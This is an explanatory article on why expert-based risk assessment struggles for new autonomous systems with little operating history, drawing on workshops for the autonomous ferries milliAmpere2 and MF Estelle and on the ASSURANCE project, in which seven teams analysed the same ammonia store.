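# The limits of expert-based risk assessment for new autonomous systems with little operating history

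## What a risk assessment is, and why new autonomous systems depend on experts for it

A risk assessment is a procedure for finding out what could go wrong with a system, judging how likely and how severe the consequences would be, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Engineers carry out risk assessments for process plants, aircraft, ships and spacecraft, and regulators often require one before they approve a new design. When a type of system has been in use for decades, accident statistics supply much of the information assessors need. A new autonomous system, such as a crewless passenger ferry that an operator watches from shore, has little or no operating history, which is the record of hours or voyages in real use and the failures that occurred. Its assessors must rely on what experts know about other systems and can imagine about this one.

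### Hazards, risks and the steps of an assessment

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as fog in a narrow channel or a clogged fuel filter. Risk has no single agreed definition, but most maritime studies start from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition, which consists of three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Hoem (2022), in *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, a doctoral thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, adds the question of how uncertain the answers are. She also shows that engineers need the concept of risk because one common definition of safety is the absence of accidents. A ship moving through fog without an accident is safe by that definition, though it may run aground a minute later.

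Shipping has a standard pattern for this work, the Formal Safety Assessment of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes rules for ships. The IMO uses it to weigh the costs and benefits of possible safety rules, and designers often apply it to new ships as well. It has five steps:

1. Hazard identification: a team lists what could go wrong, usually in a workshop, and ranks the entries roughly.
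2. Risk analysis: for the hazards near the top of the list, analysts trace causes and consequences and estimate probabilities.
3. Risk control options: the team proposes measures that would make an accident less likely or less harmful.
4. Cost-benefit assessment: analysts compare what each measure costs with the harm it would prevent.
5. Recommendations: the results go to the people who decide.

To rank hazards, a team normally multiplies the probability of each by its consequence to get a risk index, RI = P × C. Suppose that minor hand injuries happen ten times a year and count as one unit of harm each, while a major collision happens once in a thousand years and counts as ten thousand units. Both hazards then score ten units a year. Montewka, Wróbel and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges, solution proposals and research directions in safety and risk assessment*, object that such equal scores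 hide a difference in knowledge, since the estimate for the frequent event probably has far more information behind it. People also tend to regard a rare catastrophe as worse than many small losses, and the two hazards may call for different measures. The index leaves out all these differences. This matters more for a new technology, because a decision-maker who sees only the index cannot tell which scores are close to guesses.

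Several methods help a team with the first two steps. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team takes each part of a design and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to what should happen there. Applying "less" to the flow in a cooling pipe, for example, the team asks what could reduce the flow and what an overheated engine would do to the ship. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each component can fail and what would follow. FMEA works well for equipment whose parts fail one at a time, but less well when every part works and the problem comes from how they interact.

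A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR gates so that analysts can calculate the probability of the accident from the probabilities of the causes. For example, if a ship needs both radar and camera to detect other vessels, losing either one is enough to prevent detection, so an OR gate joins the two failures. An AND gate joins them if either sensor is enough on its own. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a model of what controls each process, including people and organisations, and analysts search the model for control actions that would be unsafe. STPA produces no probabilities, and Montewka and colleagues consider this an advantage early in a project, when nobody yet knows the exact structure of the system.

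### The ship, the control centre and the concept of operations

The IMO calls an autonomous ship a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS), meaning a ship that can to some degree operate without human interaction. It distinguishes four degrees of autonomy: a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship whose operating system makes its own decisions. A ship may move between degrees during a voyage. People still have work to do even at the highest degree. Hoem describes constrained autonomy, in which the ship acts alone within programmed limits, such as a maximum deviation from its planned track or speed, and must alert a human operator before exceeding them.

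That operator sits in a shore control centre, also known as a remote operation centre. The MUNIN project, which developed an early concept of an unmanned merchant ship, planned one for a bulk carrier between Europe and South America that would have a crew on board only when approaching or leaving port. One operator could watch several vessels from a workstation with an electronic sea chart, radar, weather data and readings from the ships' systems. The operator could get help from a supervisor, licensed engineers, or a captain ashore who was legally responsible for the ships. Hoem therefore treats the ship, its sensors and software, the communication link and the people ashore as one system. An assessment of only the hull and its computers would leave out the handover of control from software to operator, which she expects to be an essential source of risk.

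The designers of an autonomous system write a concept of operations, a document that describes how and where the system will work and which tasks will be done by software and which by people. The Norwegian Maritime Authority requires one that covers the whole operation. The project team then reviews each part of the operation for hazards and analyses the risks they pose. At this stage the assessors have the document and perhaps a prototype of the operator's screens, but no ship in service.

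### Improving a design and showing that it is safe enough

A risk assessment can serve two purposes, which Hoem, following French and colleagues, calls formative and summative. A lack of operating history harms one more than the other. A team carries out a formative assessment to improve a design. It produces a list of weak points and suggested changes, and succeeds if the next version is better. A summative assessment is meant to show that a finished or nearly finished design meets a target. Risk-based ship design, a 2009 framework for novel ships, is summative because designers calculate the ship's risk and compare it with pre-existing acceptance criteria.

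A formative assessment can work without estimates of how often events happen. In the case study in Hoem's thesis, twelve people in an online workshop on a ferry's control interface produced a long list of hazards and weak points from one scenario and an early prototype. If someone notices that an operator would have too little time to take over, the designers can act on it whether the event is likely to happen once a year or once a decade. But to show that a design stays under a limit for deaths per year, an assessor needs an estimate of deaths per year that is accurate enough to compare with the limit.

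To get approval in Norway, a project must show that an alternative design is at least as safe as a conventional one. *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, by Ramos, Thieme and colleagues, reports this requirement in its record of a meeting of 47 specialists in Trondheim in March 2019. Showing this in numbers would take an accident rate for each ship, and the new ship has none. The conventional ship's rate is also less useful than it looks. Hoem and her co-authors pointed out in 2018 that automation may prevent some accidents that crews cause today and may bring new kinds, but that it also removes the people who now avert accidents by noticing something and acting in time. Casualty statistics include the accidents that crews caused but not the ones they prevented, because nobody records those. An assessor can therefore use the statistics to estimate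 how many accidents a crewless ship might avoid, but has hardly any data for estimating how many might happen because no crew is there to prevent them.

Hoem concludes that assessors of autonomous ships should put more weight on formative, qualitative work, and that approval guidelines should acknowledge the limits of quantified analysis. Montewka and colleagues are also sympathetic to qualitative methods, but they report that some people in the industry find it hard to accept an analysis without a calculated risk, and that decision-makers usually compare options using numbers. Qualitative assessment seems the better tool for designing a ship, but a regulator must eventually approve or reject the ship, and even a good list of weak points does not provide a threshold for that decision.

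### Three reasons why the numbers are hard to get

Hoem gives three reasons why quantified risk analysis is so difficult for autonomous ships, one of which is their short or non-existent history. Assessors therefore lack frequencies and, more basically, knowledge of how such ships fail and what the failures lead to. They cannot simply use figures from crewed ships because, according to Montewka and colleagues, the existing data on collisions and groundings, the most important accident types, are hardly relevant to autonomous ships.

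Software is another reason, because an autonomous ship combines many sensors, control devices and programs whose interactions can't be seen directly and are hard to model. A human operator adds further interactions. The specialists at the Trondheim workshop argued that past software failures do not indicate future behaviour, so calculating an expected failure frequency is not feasible. A pump wears out at a rate similar to that of other pumps of its kind, while a software fault is a design mistake that causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur together. The workshop's claim is somewhat too strong, since engineers can measure how often one fixed version of a program fails under steady conditions. But that measurement becomes much less useful once developers update the program or move the ship to different waters, and developers of autonomous systems do both.

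Hoem's remaining reason is that analysts built maritime risk models around crewed ships. Few of these models account for the communication link to a shore control centre, the effect of software failures on the risk of the whole system, or encounters between conventional and autonomous vessels. Even perfect data would not make a model that omits these factors suitable for an autonomous ship.

Some of these obstacles will probably last longer than others. Researchers can write new models, and some have. Operating history accumulates, though slowly while there are few ships. The software problem is the hardest to overcome, because each substantial update makes part of that history less relevant. Hoem argues that anyone who puts numbers on the risk will have to attach a large uncertainty to them, and that until better evidence exists, experts identify the hazards, structure the model and often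 estimate the probabilities.

### What reviews of the field have found

Hoem's literature search in March 2018 returned 42 documents, but only eight papers dealt directly with risk models or hazard identification for autonomous ships. All eight acknowledged the lack of data on designs and system architectures. None looked at operational risk from the operator's point of view.

Three of the papers came from the MUNIN project, whose analysts concluded that the risk of collision and foundering could fall to around a tenth of that for crewed ships, mainly because there would be no crew fatigue. Their approach did not consider how the system would interact with the operators ashore, which is a serious gap given how favourable the estimate is. A group led by Krzysztof Wróbel reviewed 100 marine accidents and judged whether each would have happened without a crew, and whether the outcome would have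 been better or worse. Hoem found these judgements subjective and noted that they treated the unmanned ship as an ordinary ship with its bridge moved ashore. Only one paper, by Thieme and Utne, put numbers into its model, a Bayesian network with an underwater vehicle as the case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors in which the probability of each state depends on the factors that feed into it.

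Hoem wrote in 2022 that the same search would by then give a completely different review. *Qualitative Risk Assessment Methodology for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025), by a team at the Korean Register, which classifies and certifies ships, summarizes three later reviews. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hazard identification and risk analysis of maritime autonomous surface ships*, covered 62 studies. Chaal and colleagues counted 417 papers from 2011 to 2022, and Yuzui and Kaneko selected 47 studies from January 2018 to March 2023. The reviewers searched for different things, so their totals are not comparable, but the literature has clearly grown. STPA is now the most common qualitative method, Bayesian networks are frequent in quantitative work, and many researchers combine the two. *Comprehensive literature review of systemic safety analysis*, which covers 76 maritime papers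 from 2015 to 2024, has similar findings. STPA is the most common method, more than half of the papers concern autonomous vessels, and interest is growing in combining methods to produce numerical results.

The Korean Register's method is one such combination. Analysts first list the functions a ship needs to operate, such as planning a route and detecting other vessels. For each function, they record the information required and the agent that performs the function. This agent is the officer of the watch on a conventional ship but may be a program on an autonomous one. Participants in a hazard workshop then work out how each function could degrade or fail. The method's diagrams are designed so that analysts can later convert them into fault trees.

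The fault trees still need probabilities, though, and better methods do not supply them. *A multi-method approach to navigational risk assessment for maritime autonomous surface ships* combines an extended form of FMEA with a Bayesian network and handles uncertainty by merging the judgements of independent experts, with more weight for those considered more reliable. The mathematics is more elaborate than in the 2018 papers, but it still depends on expert opinion.

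### Three limits of assessments that rest on experts

Hoem's thesis ends with her own method, a scenario workshop centred on the shore operator, and a list of seven weaknesses in that method. Two of them, along with a general warning she gives before the list, apply well beyond her method.

The results depend on the expertise and experience that the participants bring. Hoem says this of her own workshop, and Montewka and colleagues report the same of STPA, where the analysts' background and working experience affected the outcome even though the researchers had consulted experts to limit that effect. They also found that STPA studies of autonomous ships agreed with quantitative analyses wherever the two could be compared, but they explain that the studies may have agreed because they drew on similar literature or on experts with similar experience. Agreement between two analyses is weak evidence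 if both have the same gap in knowledge. One likely gap is practical seafaring, since the designers of these ships often have no experience of operating a vessel.

Hoem, citing a 2019 article by Elms, warns that no risk assessment should be used mechanically. A team can complete every row of a worksheet and still miss an important hazard. This seems especially likely with new systems, because checklists are based on older ones.

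Finally, work that nobody does yet is hard to imagine. An expert on ship bridges knows what a tired officer does at four in the morning, but a shore control centre is a different workplace, and maritime accident reports have not covered remote control. When Hoem wrote, little was known even about what skills and training shore control operators would need.

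## How a workshop turns what its participants know into a list of hazards

A workshop's list of hazards depends on who attends, what they have read beforehand and which questions the facilitator asks. Hoem held a workshop for her thesis with Erik Veitch and Kjetil Vasstein. It is a useful example because the three published their preparations, their prompts and the participants' criticism along with the findings.

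### A method from the oil and gas industry

Hoem adapted her method from CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis), which dates from 1990. Norway's oil and gas industry uses CRIOP to check whether a control room can handle normal operation, maintenance, disturbances and emergencies. Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues wrote the current version for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Its main elements are checklists for the design of a control centre, an analysis of key scenarios, and a forum where designers and managers meet people with operating experience. The checklists contain what the industry learned from earlier control rooms. The scenario analysis suits a new system better, because a team can work through imagined events without a record of real ones.

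In a scenario analysis, the team follows one critical sequence of events from the operator's point of view. The team mainly produces a list of weak points, which are conditions, design flaws or safety problems that would make it harder for the operator to notice a situation, interpret it, plan a response or act. The team then looks for measures against each weak point. The analysis uses no risk matrix and requires no probability calculations. A full CRIOP study covers several scenarios over several days, whereas Hoem had two hours and one scenario.

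### Preparing the milliAmpere2 workshop

The subject was a control interface for milliAmpere2, an autonomous passenger ferry for an urban canal in Trondheim. The technology company Zeabuz had written the ferry's concept of operations in 2021. The document did not cover a shore control centre, because a safety operator would at first travel on board. The operator could make the ferry hold its position or drop anchor, steer it manually, use the radio, and call the harbour authorities or the emergency services. Zeabuz suggested moving the job ashore later, in steps.

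Hoem's team therefore had to work out what a shore operator would do. They based this on the ferry's design, the safety operator's tasks and experience from remote control of offshore installations. They described the shore operator's tasks in a background document, along with the ferry's operating area, the interface and the emergency procedures. Every participant received the document in advance.

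The scenario came from an earlier hazard analysis by Zeabuz, facilitated by the Norwegian classification society DNV. One critical situation on its list was the handover, when the automation asks a person to take control. In the story Hoem's team built around it, a partly submerged log floats into the ferry's path. The ferry stops, holds its position automatically and notifies the operator ashore, who has to assess the situation and can take manual control by turning a switch.

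CRIOP teams in the oil and gas industry have a better source of scenarios, since Norway's petroleum regulator publishes a list of defined hazard and accident situations with its annual figures on risk. Hoem notes that shipping has no such list. Choosing a scenario for a new ferry is therefore also an expert judgement, and a workshop group is unlikely to examine a situation that nobody thought of during the first analysis.

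The team drew the scenario as a STEP diagram (Sequentially Timed Events Plotting). Each person or object that affects events has its own row, the events appear as boxes in chronological order, and arrows show what causes what. Screenshots from a simulator showed the participants what the operator would see at each event, such as the camera view with the ferry's speed, heading and number of passengers. A diagram like this will probably also reveal disagreements, such as when a programmer and an interface designer expect different behavior from the ferry at the same event.

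The twelve participants included the four members of the design and engineering team. CRIOP requires the end user to attend, but the job of shore operator did not exist, so Hoem's team invited mariners and people from companies that work with automated guided vehicles and driverless shuttle buses as substitutes. Engineers, interaction designers and specialists in human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with technical systems, also took part. The team recruited them through its laboratory's network and by convenience sampling, choosing suitable people who were easy to reach.

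### Two hours of prompts and notes

Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, the participants met by video and worked on a digital whiteboard that showed the diagram. The facilitator wrote down their suggestions as notes, and they could also post their own notes anonymously. Yellow notes were for hazards and safety issues, and green notes were for measures.

A CRIOP team normally works through the steps in order, using checklists of questions. Hoem's team merged the steps into one brainstorming session because time was short, few participants knew the method and the interface was only a first version. For each event, the facilitator could ask how the operator would learn of it, what the screen would show, what would happen without that information, how the operator could misunderstand it, and which wrong decisions might follow. The facilitator could also prompt participants with shorter cues, such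 as "available time" and "goal conflicts".

In the log scenario, for example, the group could ask whether the operator would notice the message, and then whether they would know which object had stopped the ferry. The group's findings on where messages should appear and on marking the detected object look like answers to these questions.

The facilitator let the discussion drift to topics outside the diagram. Participants commented on how probable a hazard was, but they had instructions to suggest more measures rather than spend long on disagreements about probability or severity. This is probably a sensible use of two hours for improving a design, but it leaves the developers with a long list and little guidance on what to fix first.

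### What the group found, and what they needed to know to find it

Participants could post anonymously, so nobody can trace every finding to a person. But the content of the findings gives a fair idea of the knowledge participants used to produce them.

| Weak point | What the group asked for | Knowledge it probably required |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of operations did not cover the shore operator's duties | A list of situations that need immediate intervention, task descriptions, and requirements for skills and training | Experience of supervising a vessel or vehicle |
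| There was no alarm philosophy, meaning no principles for what should trigger an alarm and how | More than notifications on a screen | Human factors and control-room practice |
| Messages appeared in the lower left corner | Messages in the centre of the main screen | Interface design |
| The operator could misunderstand which object the ferry had detected | A box around the object and a display of the collision zone | How the detection software works, and interface design |
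| There was no plan for what follows a "safe state" | An emergency strategy, with resources to pick up passengers and resume service | Experience of operating vessels with passengers |
| The operator had no way to report accidents, incidents and near-accidents | A safety management system | Safety management in an existing industry |
| Nobody had settled how the control centre would deal with maintenance | An answer, and a display of the condition of the technical systems | Engineering and daily operation |

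The gap in the safe-state procedure shows what someone who doesn't work on the software can add. In the ferry's design, a safe state means that the vessel holds its position or lies at anchor. This leaves the passengers on a stationary boat in the middle of a canal without crew, and someone has to fetch them. A programmer could reasonably regard the problem as solved once the ferry is in a safe state, but anyone who has been responsible for passengers would probably think of this quickly.

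The preparation helped participants notice the missing operator duties as much as the discussion did. Zeabuz had written its document for an operator on board, who can look around and talk to the passengers. Once Hoem's team moved the operator to a desk on land, the participants could see how much the document left out about when and how to intervene.

Several notes dealt with general hazards, the overall structure of the system and gaps in responsibility rather than with any event in the diagram. Hoem thinks an analysis of individual hazardous events might have missed these issues. Some of the most important material may therefore have come from letting participants discuss matters outside the scenario.

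The documents also limited what the group could find. The concept of operations did not describe how a control centre would be organised, so the scenario had one operator and one ferry. A real centre might have several operators watching a fleet, and the group did not analyse hazards that come from teamwork among operators.

Other findings were less useful because they came late. The participants identified risks in communication and emergency preparedness, and addressing them could require a two-way communication system and automatic fire detection and sprinklers on the top side of the ferry. The ferry had none of these and was already in the final phase of construction, when changes are expensive. One participant asked why the control centre was still at the design stage.

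### How the participants judged their own work

After the workshop, Hoem's team asked the participants open questions about the method, so there are no scores to compare. All participants accepted the scenario as possible. Many said it was easy to understand and that this helped them discuss "what if" questions, and several said they had learned a new way to assess risk. They also wanted experts to help choose the scenarios, a better structure for the brainstorming, more time and more than one scenario. Some found it hard to judge a system whose architecture they knew little about.

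Every participant read the analysis report afterwards and confirmed that they believed the results. This helps check whether the facilitator recorded the discussion correctly and whether the weak points are real, but it is much weaker evidence that the list is complete. If nobody in the group knew enough to think of a hazard during the workshop, the same people are unlikely to notice its absence when they read the report. Hoem acknowledges the danger of omissions, and adds that some participants had already made decisions about the interface they were assessing.

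The evidence on reliability is weaker still. Hoem's team defined reliability as whether a similar study would reproduce the results, and asked participants whether similar studies confirmed them. The main support is that several of the hazards had already come up briefly in Zeabuz's earlier analysis. Nobody repeated the workshop with another group. Hoem expects results to vary with the participants, and says the purpose is to provide a method for finding hazards rather than to get the same list every time.

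She also argues that the method's validity is high because the oil and gas industry recognises it as a valuable way to check control centres. That argument applies only partly to milliAmpere2, whose group had to work without anyone from a similar control room. The method treats such a participant as essential, and a CRIOP team in the oil and gas industry can invite one.

### A workshop with a working operator

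By 2025, analysts could ask people with experience of an autonomous ferry in daily service. MF Estelle, an electric catamaran for up to 25 passengers, entered service in Stockholm in 2023. According to the technology news site New Atlas, a deck officer on board looks after the passengers and can take over. The site also describes a trial of remote supervision from a centre about 600 km away that has a copy of the ferry's bridge system. According to *Rethinking emergency response on autonomous ferries*, an article from the Research Institutes of Sweden (RISE), the ferry should eventually sail without staff, supervised from land.

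*Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries* (Park, Johnsen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a CRIOP workshop for the planned control centre, in which Estelle's operator described his difficulties and concerns. Park and colleagues call it the first use of CRIOP for a remote operation centre for autonomous ships. Hoem's earlier workshop used only an adapted scenario analysis, while the Estelle group also worked through the checklists. SINTEF (2025) lists the ferry among the first uses of the new version of CRIOP, along with a remotely operated platform and a planned fleet of autonomous freight vehicles.

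Some of the results resemble those from Trondheim. The Estelle group wanted an analysis of the operator's tasks, as well as alarms and cameras to keep the operator aware of the situation. The group also raised subjects that are not among the main weak points of milliAmpere2. The operator must communicate with vessel traffic services and emergency centres as well as passengers. A collision could happen in heavy traffic. A fire could break out on the ferry, or in the control centre, where it might force the operator to leave.

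It is unclear whether the operator's presence led to these additions, because the two workshops also differed in other ways. The Estelle group had checklists and more than one critical scenario, and could draw on the ferry's time in service. A group without an operator could also have thought of a fire in the control centre.

The question of duties remained open even with the operator present. Park and colleagues' questions for human factors work still include who the remote operators will be, what they will be responsible for and how they will manage passengers on an unmanned vessel. Estelle had sailed with staff on board, so its operator knew the ferry, the route and the passengers, but presumably had little or no experience of running it alone from land. Choosing better participants reduces the difficulty of imagining that job but does not remove it.

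Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, added another kind of practical knowledge, that of rescue professionals. These professionals joined a simulated remote operator and simulated passengers in a study of a series of emergencies on an uncrewed river ferry: a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection to shore. They can help answer a question the milliAmpere2 group left open, which is what happens after a ferry has stopped and its passengers need help.

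### Hazards outside the boundary of the analysis

A team can also miss hazards by drawing the system's boundary too tightly before the search begins. Valdez Banda, Kannos and colleagues (2019), in *A systemic hazard analysis and management process for the concept design phase*, used STPA to analyse two autonomous ferries planned for the Finnish city of Turku. They wanted safety management to begin in the earliest design phase and to give designers information they could trace to its source.

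The shore control centre was outside the scope of their analysis. Hoem reviewed the hazards they found and sorted them into technical hazards such as component failure, environmental hazards such as strong currents, and passenger hazards such as falling overboard or becoming ill. None involved a shore operator misreading a screen or taking over too late. Yet several of the proposed safety measures relied on a control centre, for example to talk to passengers or detect faults remotely, and the analysis did not examine how the centre could fail to do this. It also did not establish who would be responsible for the passengers during a crossing.

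Analysts often use STPA to study how people and automation interact, so the method does not explain the omission. Hoem suspects that it came from the ship design spiral, the design process on which the team based its work. The spiral is a concept about 60 years old that does not include human factors. Her explanation is plausible, but she is guessing at other people's reasons. Whatever the reason, the analysis excluded the control room, so an expert on control rooms could have contributed little to it.

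A wide enough system boundary does not guarantee useful findings either. Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, applied STPA to a remotely controlled ship and put the operator, the interface and the autonomous control system at the centre of their model. They identified twelve hazards and a series of unsafe control actions, such as an operator sending a wrong command because the interface is confusing, or being unable to override the automation because the interface does not allow it. But they worked from secondary data and a simplified reference system, which they acknowledge may limit the accuracy and practical relevance of their results.

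A confusing interface could be a hazard on any remotely controlled ship. The participants in the milliAmpere2 workshop in Trondheim had a particular interface in front of them and could say that its messages were in the wrong corner, which a designer can fix quickly. But Hasbullah and Theotokatos searched more systematically. They checked for commands that were missing, wrong, too early, too late or too long, while the workshop depended on what came to mind in two hours. Hoem herself suggests adding such categories to the scenario analysis.

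### How the choice of experts can tilt a result

Hoem had seen the effect of selection in a study she and her co-authors published in 2019 on whether autonomous technology could improve shipping's accident statistics. She collected opinions at a 2018 meeting of the Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships and interviewed five members during the breaks. She asked them which features of the technology would make shipping safer and what its risks were. The co-authors then acted as an expert group, sorted the answers and discussed them over further rounds.

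The group arrived at fifteen effects of replacing a conventional ship with an unmanned one, such as less danger to the crew and dependence on a communication link. They judged each effect in three respects:

- For the types of accident that happen today, they expected twelve effects to lower the risk, three to be neutral and none to raise it.
- For new types of accident, they expected six effects to raise the risk and nine to be neutral. They did not allow a favourable rating here, since a change cannot improve a risk that is still unknown.
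- For accidents that crews now prevent, they expected four effects to lower the risk, ten to be neutral and one to raise it.

The ratings for accidents that crews now prevent look especially optimistic. The group accepted that an unmanned ship would lack a crew's feel for the vessel and its surroundings, and that nobody might be able to inspect equipment that reported a fault. But they rated both effects as neutral for these accidents, even though one might expect the loss of people who notice and repair things to matter most here.

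The participants were mostly developers of autonomous technology and researchers at a university centre for autonomous marine operations. Hoem writes that many had strong faith in the technology, and calls them technology optimists. They argued that developers would work hard to make the ships safe, and that nobody would introduce the ships unless they were at least as safe as crewed ones. The second argument comes close to assuming what an assessor has to find out, which is whether a particular design is safe enough to enter service.

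Hoem and her co-authors tried to balance the optimism with contrary evidence, but she concedes that a bias remained. It became more obvious when they presented the results at a human factors conference. Specialists there questioned whether automation would reduce human error, since designers and manufacturers make errors too. They also objected to treating "human error" as a simple cause, and to statistics attributing about 80% of maritime accidents to it. Hoem agrees that the figure is poorly supported.

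This debate shows that the favourable picture partly reflected who attended the 2018 meeting. It does not prove that the developers were wrong, because human factors specialists have professional leanings too, and Hoem does not report that anyone repeated the ratings with them as the panel. The milliAmpere2 workshop had a broader group, but four of the twelve participants came from the design and engineering team, and enthusiasts for autonomous ferries are more likely than sceptics to be in a ferry laboratory's network.

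### Which experts a workshop needs

An assessment of this kind needs people who know the system, people who know the operation, human factors specialists, and someone who knows the method and can turn what the others know into a usable list of hazards. They cannot easily replace one another. An engineer can say whether the ferry's cameras would detect a mostly submerged log, while a mariner can say how a small ferry moves once someone takes the controls. A human factors specialist knows that a person who has watched an uneventful screen for hours may overlook a message.

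Hoem's remarks on expertise seem to contradict each other. She lists as a strength of her method that participants "do not need extensive expert knowledge to facilitate the analysis", but she also writes that the method is limited because it requires thorough knowledge of the system and the quality of the results depends on the experts' contributions.

The two statements are mostly compatible, because the first is about the method and the second is about the subject. A mariner can read a STEP diagram after a short introduction and start naming problems. STPA is harder to use because it requires a detailed model of the control structure and training in the method. The scenario analysis therefore makes it easier for people with practical experience to contribute, but it does not replace their knowledge, and a group of beginners could follow every step and still produce a poor list of hazards.

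The claim about facilitating is harder to accept. Hoem says the facilitator should challenge common assumptions, for example that operators will use automation sensibly without special training, or that designers have covered every operating condition. This requires a good knowledge of human factors. The job was probably harder than usual in Trondheim, because the group did not apply the checklists systematically and the facilitator had to choose prompts during the discussion. Hoem also warns that a confusing diagram leads to a poor analysis, so whoever draws it must understand the system.

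The organisers need expertise too, since they decide whose experience is relevant. For milliAmpere2, they had to judge which existing jobs were most like a new job that nobody had done yet. Mariners know the rules for avoiding collisions but may never have supervised a vessel through a camera, while people who work with driverless shuttle buses may know remote supervision but not currents or anchors. Hoem suggests that mariners from highly automated bridges might be a better match, depending on what the job turns out to require. To choose well, the organisers need some idea of where the hazards are before the workshop starts. If they have not thought about evacuation, for example, they have little reason to invite anyone from the rescue services.

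## What changes, and what is missed, when a different team does the analysis

The milliAmpere2 workshop has not been repeated, so nobody knows how much of its list depended on the ferry and how much on who attended. Researchers have repeated assessments of other systems, including a chemical plant and hospital wards, with different teams. The results show how much an assessment can change when other competent people do it, and give some idea of what every team misses.

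An analysis is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) use a definition by Aven and Heide that distinguishes three kinds of repetition. The same team can run its method again, a different team can use the same method and data, or a different team can receive only the scope and objectives and choose everything else itself.

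Autonomous ships are closest to the last case. According to Manzur Tirado, Brown and Valdez Banda (2020), in *Risk and Safety Management of Autonomous Systems*, the maritime industry has no agreed method for these systems. Even within one industry, people choose methods according to their knowledge, training and confidence. Two consultancies assessing the same ferry would therefore probably differ in their methods as well as their opinions.

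### Seven teams and one ammonia store

In the European ASSURANCE project, seven teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a classification society and the British safety regulator. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the results and looked for the causes of the differences.

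The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of liquid ammonia, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for tanker trucks. All teams received the same documents, could ask the staff questions and could visit the site once. They then searched for hazards in their own ways. Some worked backwards from an accident, some went through the equipment asking what could deviate or fail, and others divided the plant into areas and used checklists of possible releases.

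The lists of scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important hazardous events. This is encouraging, though an ammonia store is much easier to analyse than a crewless ferry. The teams had decades of data on tanks, pipes and valves, and they did not analyse human and managerial factors in detail. They agreed on the scenarios that matter most for the calculated risk, but Lauridsen and colleagues warn against assuming that they would agree equally well on how to prevent accidents, because the techniques differ greatly in which hazards and preventive measures they reveal.

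The teams agreed far less on the numbers. They all assessed the same eleven scenarios, and for some of these the highest estimated frequency was more than 10,000 times the lowest. Estimates for a break in the connection between a tanker truck and its unloading arm ranged from about once in seven million years to about once in 270 years.

Estimates of the consequences also varied. For the sudden rupture of a pressurised tank in unfavourable weather, one team calculated that concentrations lethal to 1% of people would reach 570 metres from the tank, while another calculated 3,800 metres. The safety zone a planner drew would depend heavily on which team's report they had.

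The teams agreed more on the rankings than on the frequencies. All six teams that calculated probabilities put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely events, and four of them put a break at the ship's unloading arm among the most likely. The seventh team produced almost the reverse order. It counted how many independent failures would have to occur together to cause an accident, without estimating how likely each failure was. By its count, one or two failures could rupture the truck's tank, while a break at the ship's arm required more than three. Even a decision-maker who wanted only a ranking could therefore have received nearly opposite advice from two competent teams.

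### Differences in scope and differences in judgement

Some of the spread had simple causes. Analysts often estimate the chance of a pipe rupture by multiplying the pipe's length by a failure rate per metre. For the pipeline that feeds the store, the teams used lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of 100. For another pipe, one team assumed 20 hours of use a year while others assumed constant use.

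The coordinators then ran a second round with common assumptions. Every pipe was 10 metres long, three of the pipes were in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the number of ship and truck deliveries was the same for everyone. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest in each round, calculated from the frequencies that Lauridsen and colleagues list.

| Event | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
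|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch ammonia pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Break at the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Break at the truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about the two pipes came from differences in scope and operating assumptions, and it shrank once every team analysed the same length of pipe in use for the same time. This was not true of the other three events. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude (factors of 10 to 100), except for the truck's unloading arm, but in their figures the spread for the ship's arm and the truck's tank also exceeds this range. The disagreement about the truck's tank grew because one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first.

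The estimates for the truck's unloading arm best show how the teams' judgements differed. One team divided the event into four causes: the arm could break, the truck could move by accident, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect the flanges badly. General failure data existed only for the arm breaking, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without this team's estimate, the highest would be only about 40 times the lowest.

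The outlying team may have been right to give so much weight to trucks moving and people making bad connections. ASSURANCE compared the teams with one another and had no true accident rate to check them against. An assessor of a crewless ferry must also decide whether to include causes that have no data. Including them makes the analysis more complete but makes the result depend more on guesswork.

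Teams also made different judgements about the data. Some took different failure rates from the same source because they disagreed about which was relevant. Only some teams applied a correction factor for vibration and corrosion.

The teams also interpreted the wording of scenarios differently. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated ammonia tank, some teams assumed that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke while the concrete wall around it held the ammonia, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk.

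In one case, the teams disagreed because the science was unsettled. When refrigerated ammonia spills onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. Clearer instructions could make the teams use the same figure, but that figure could still be wrong.

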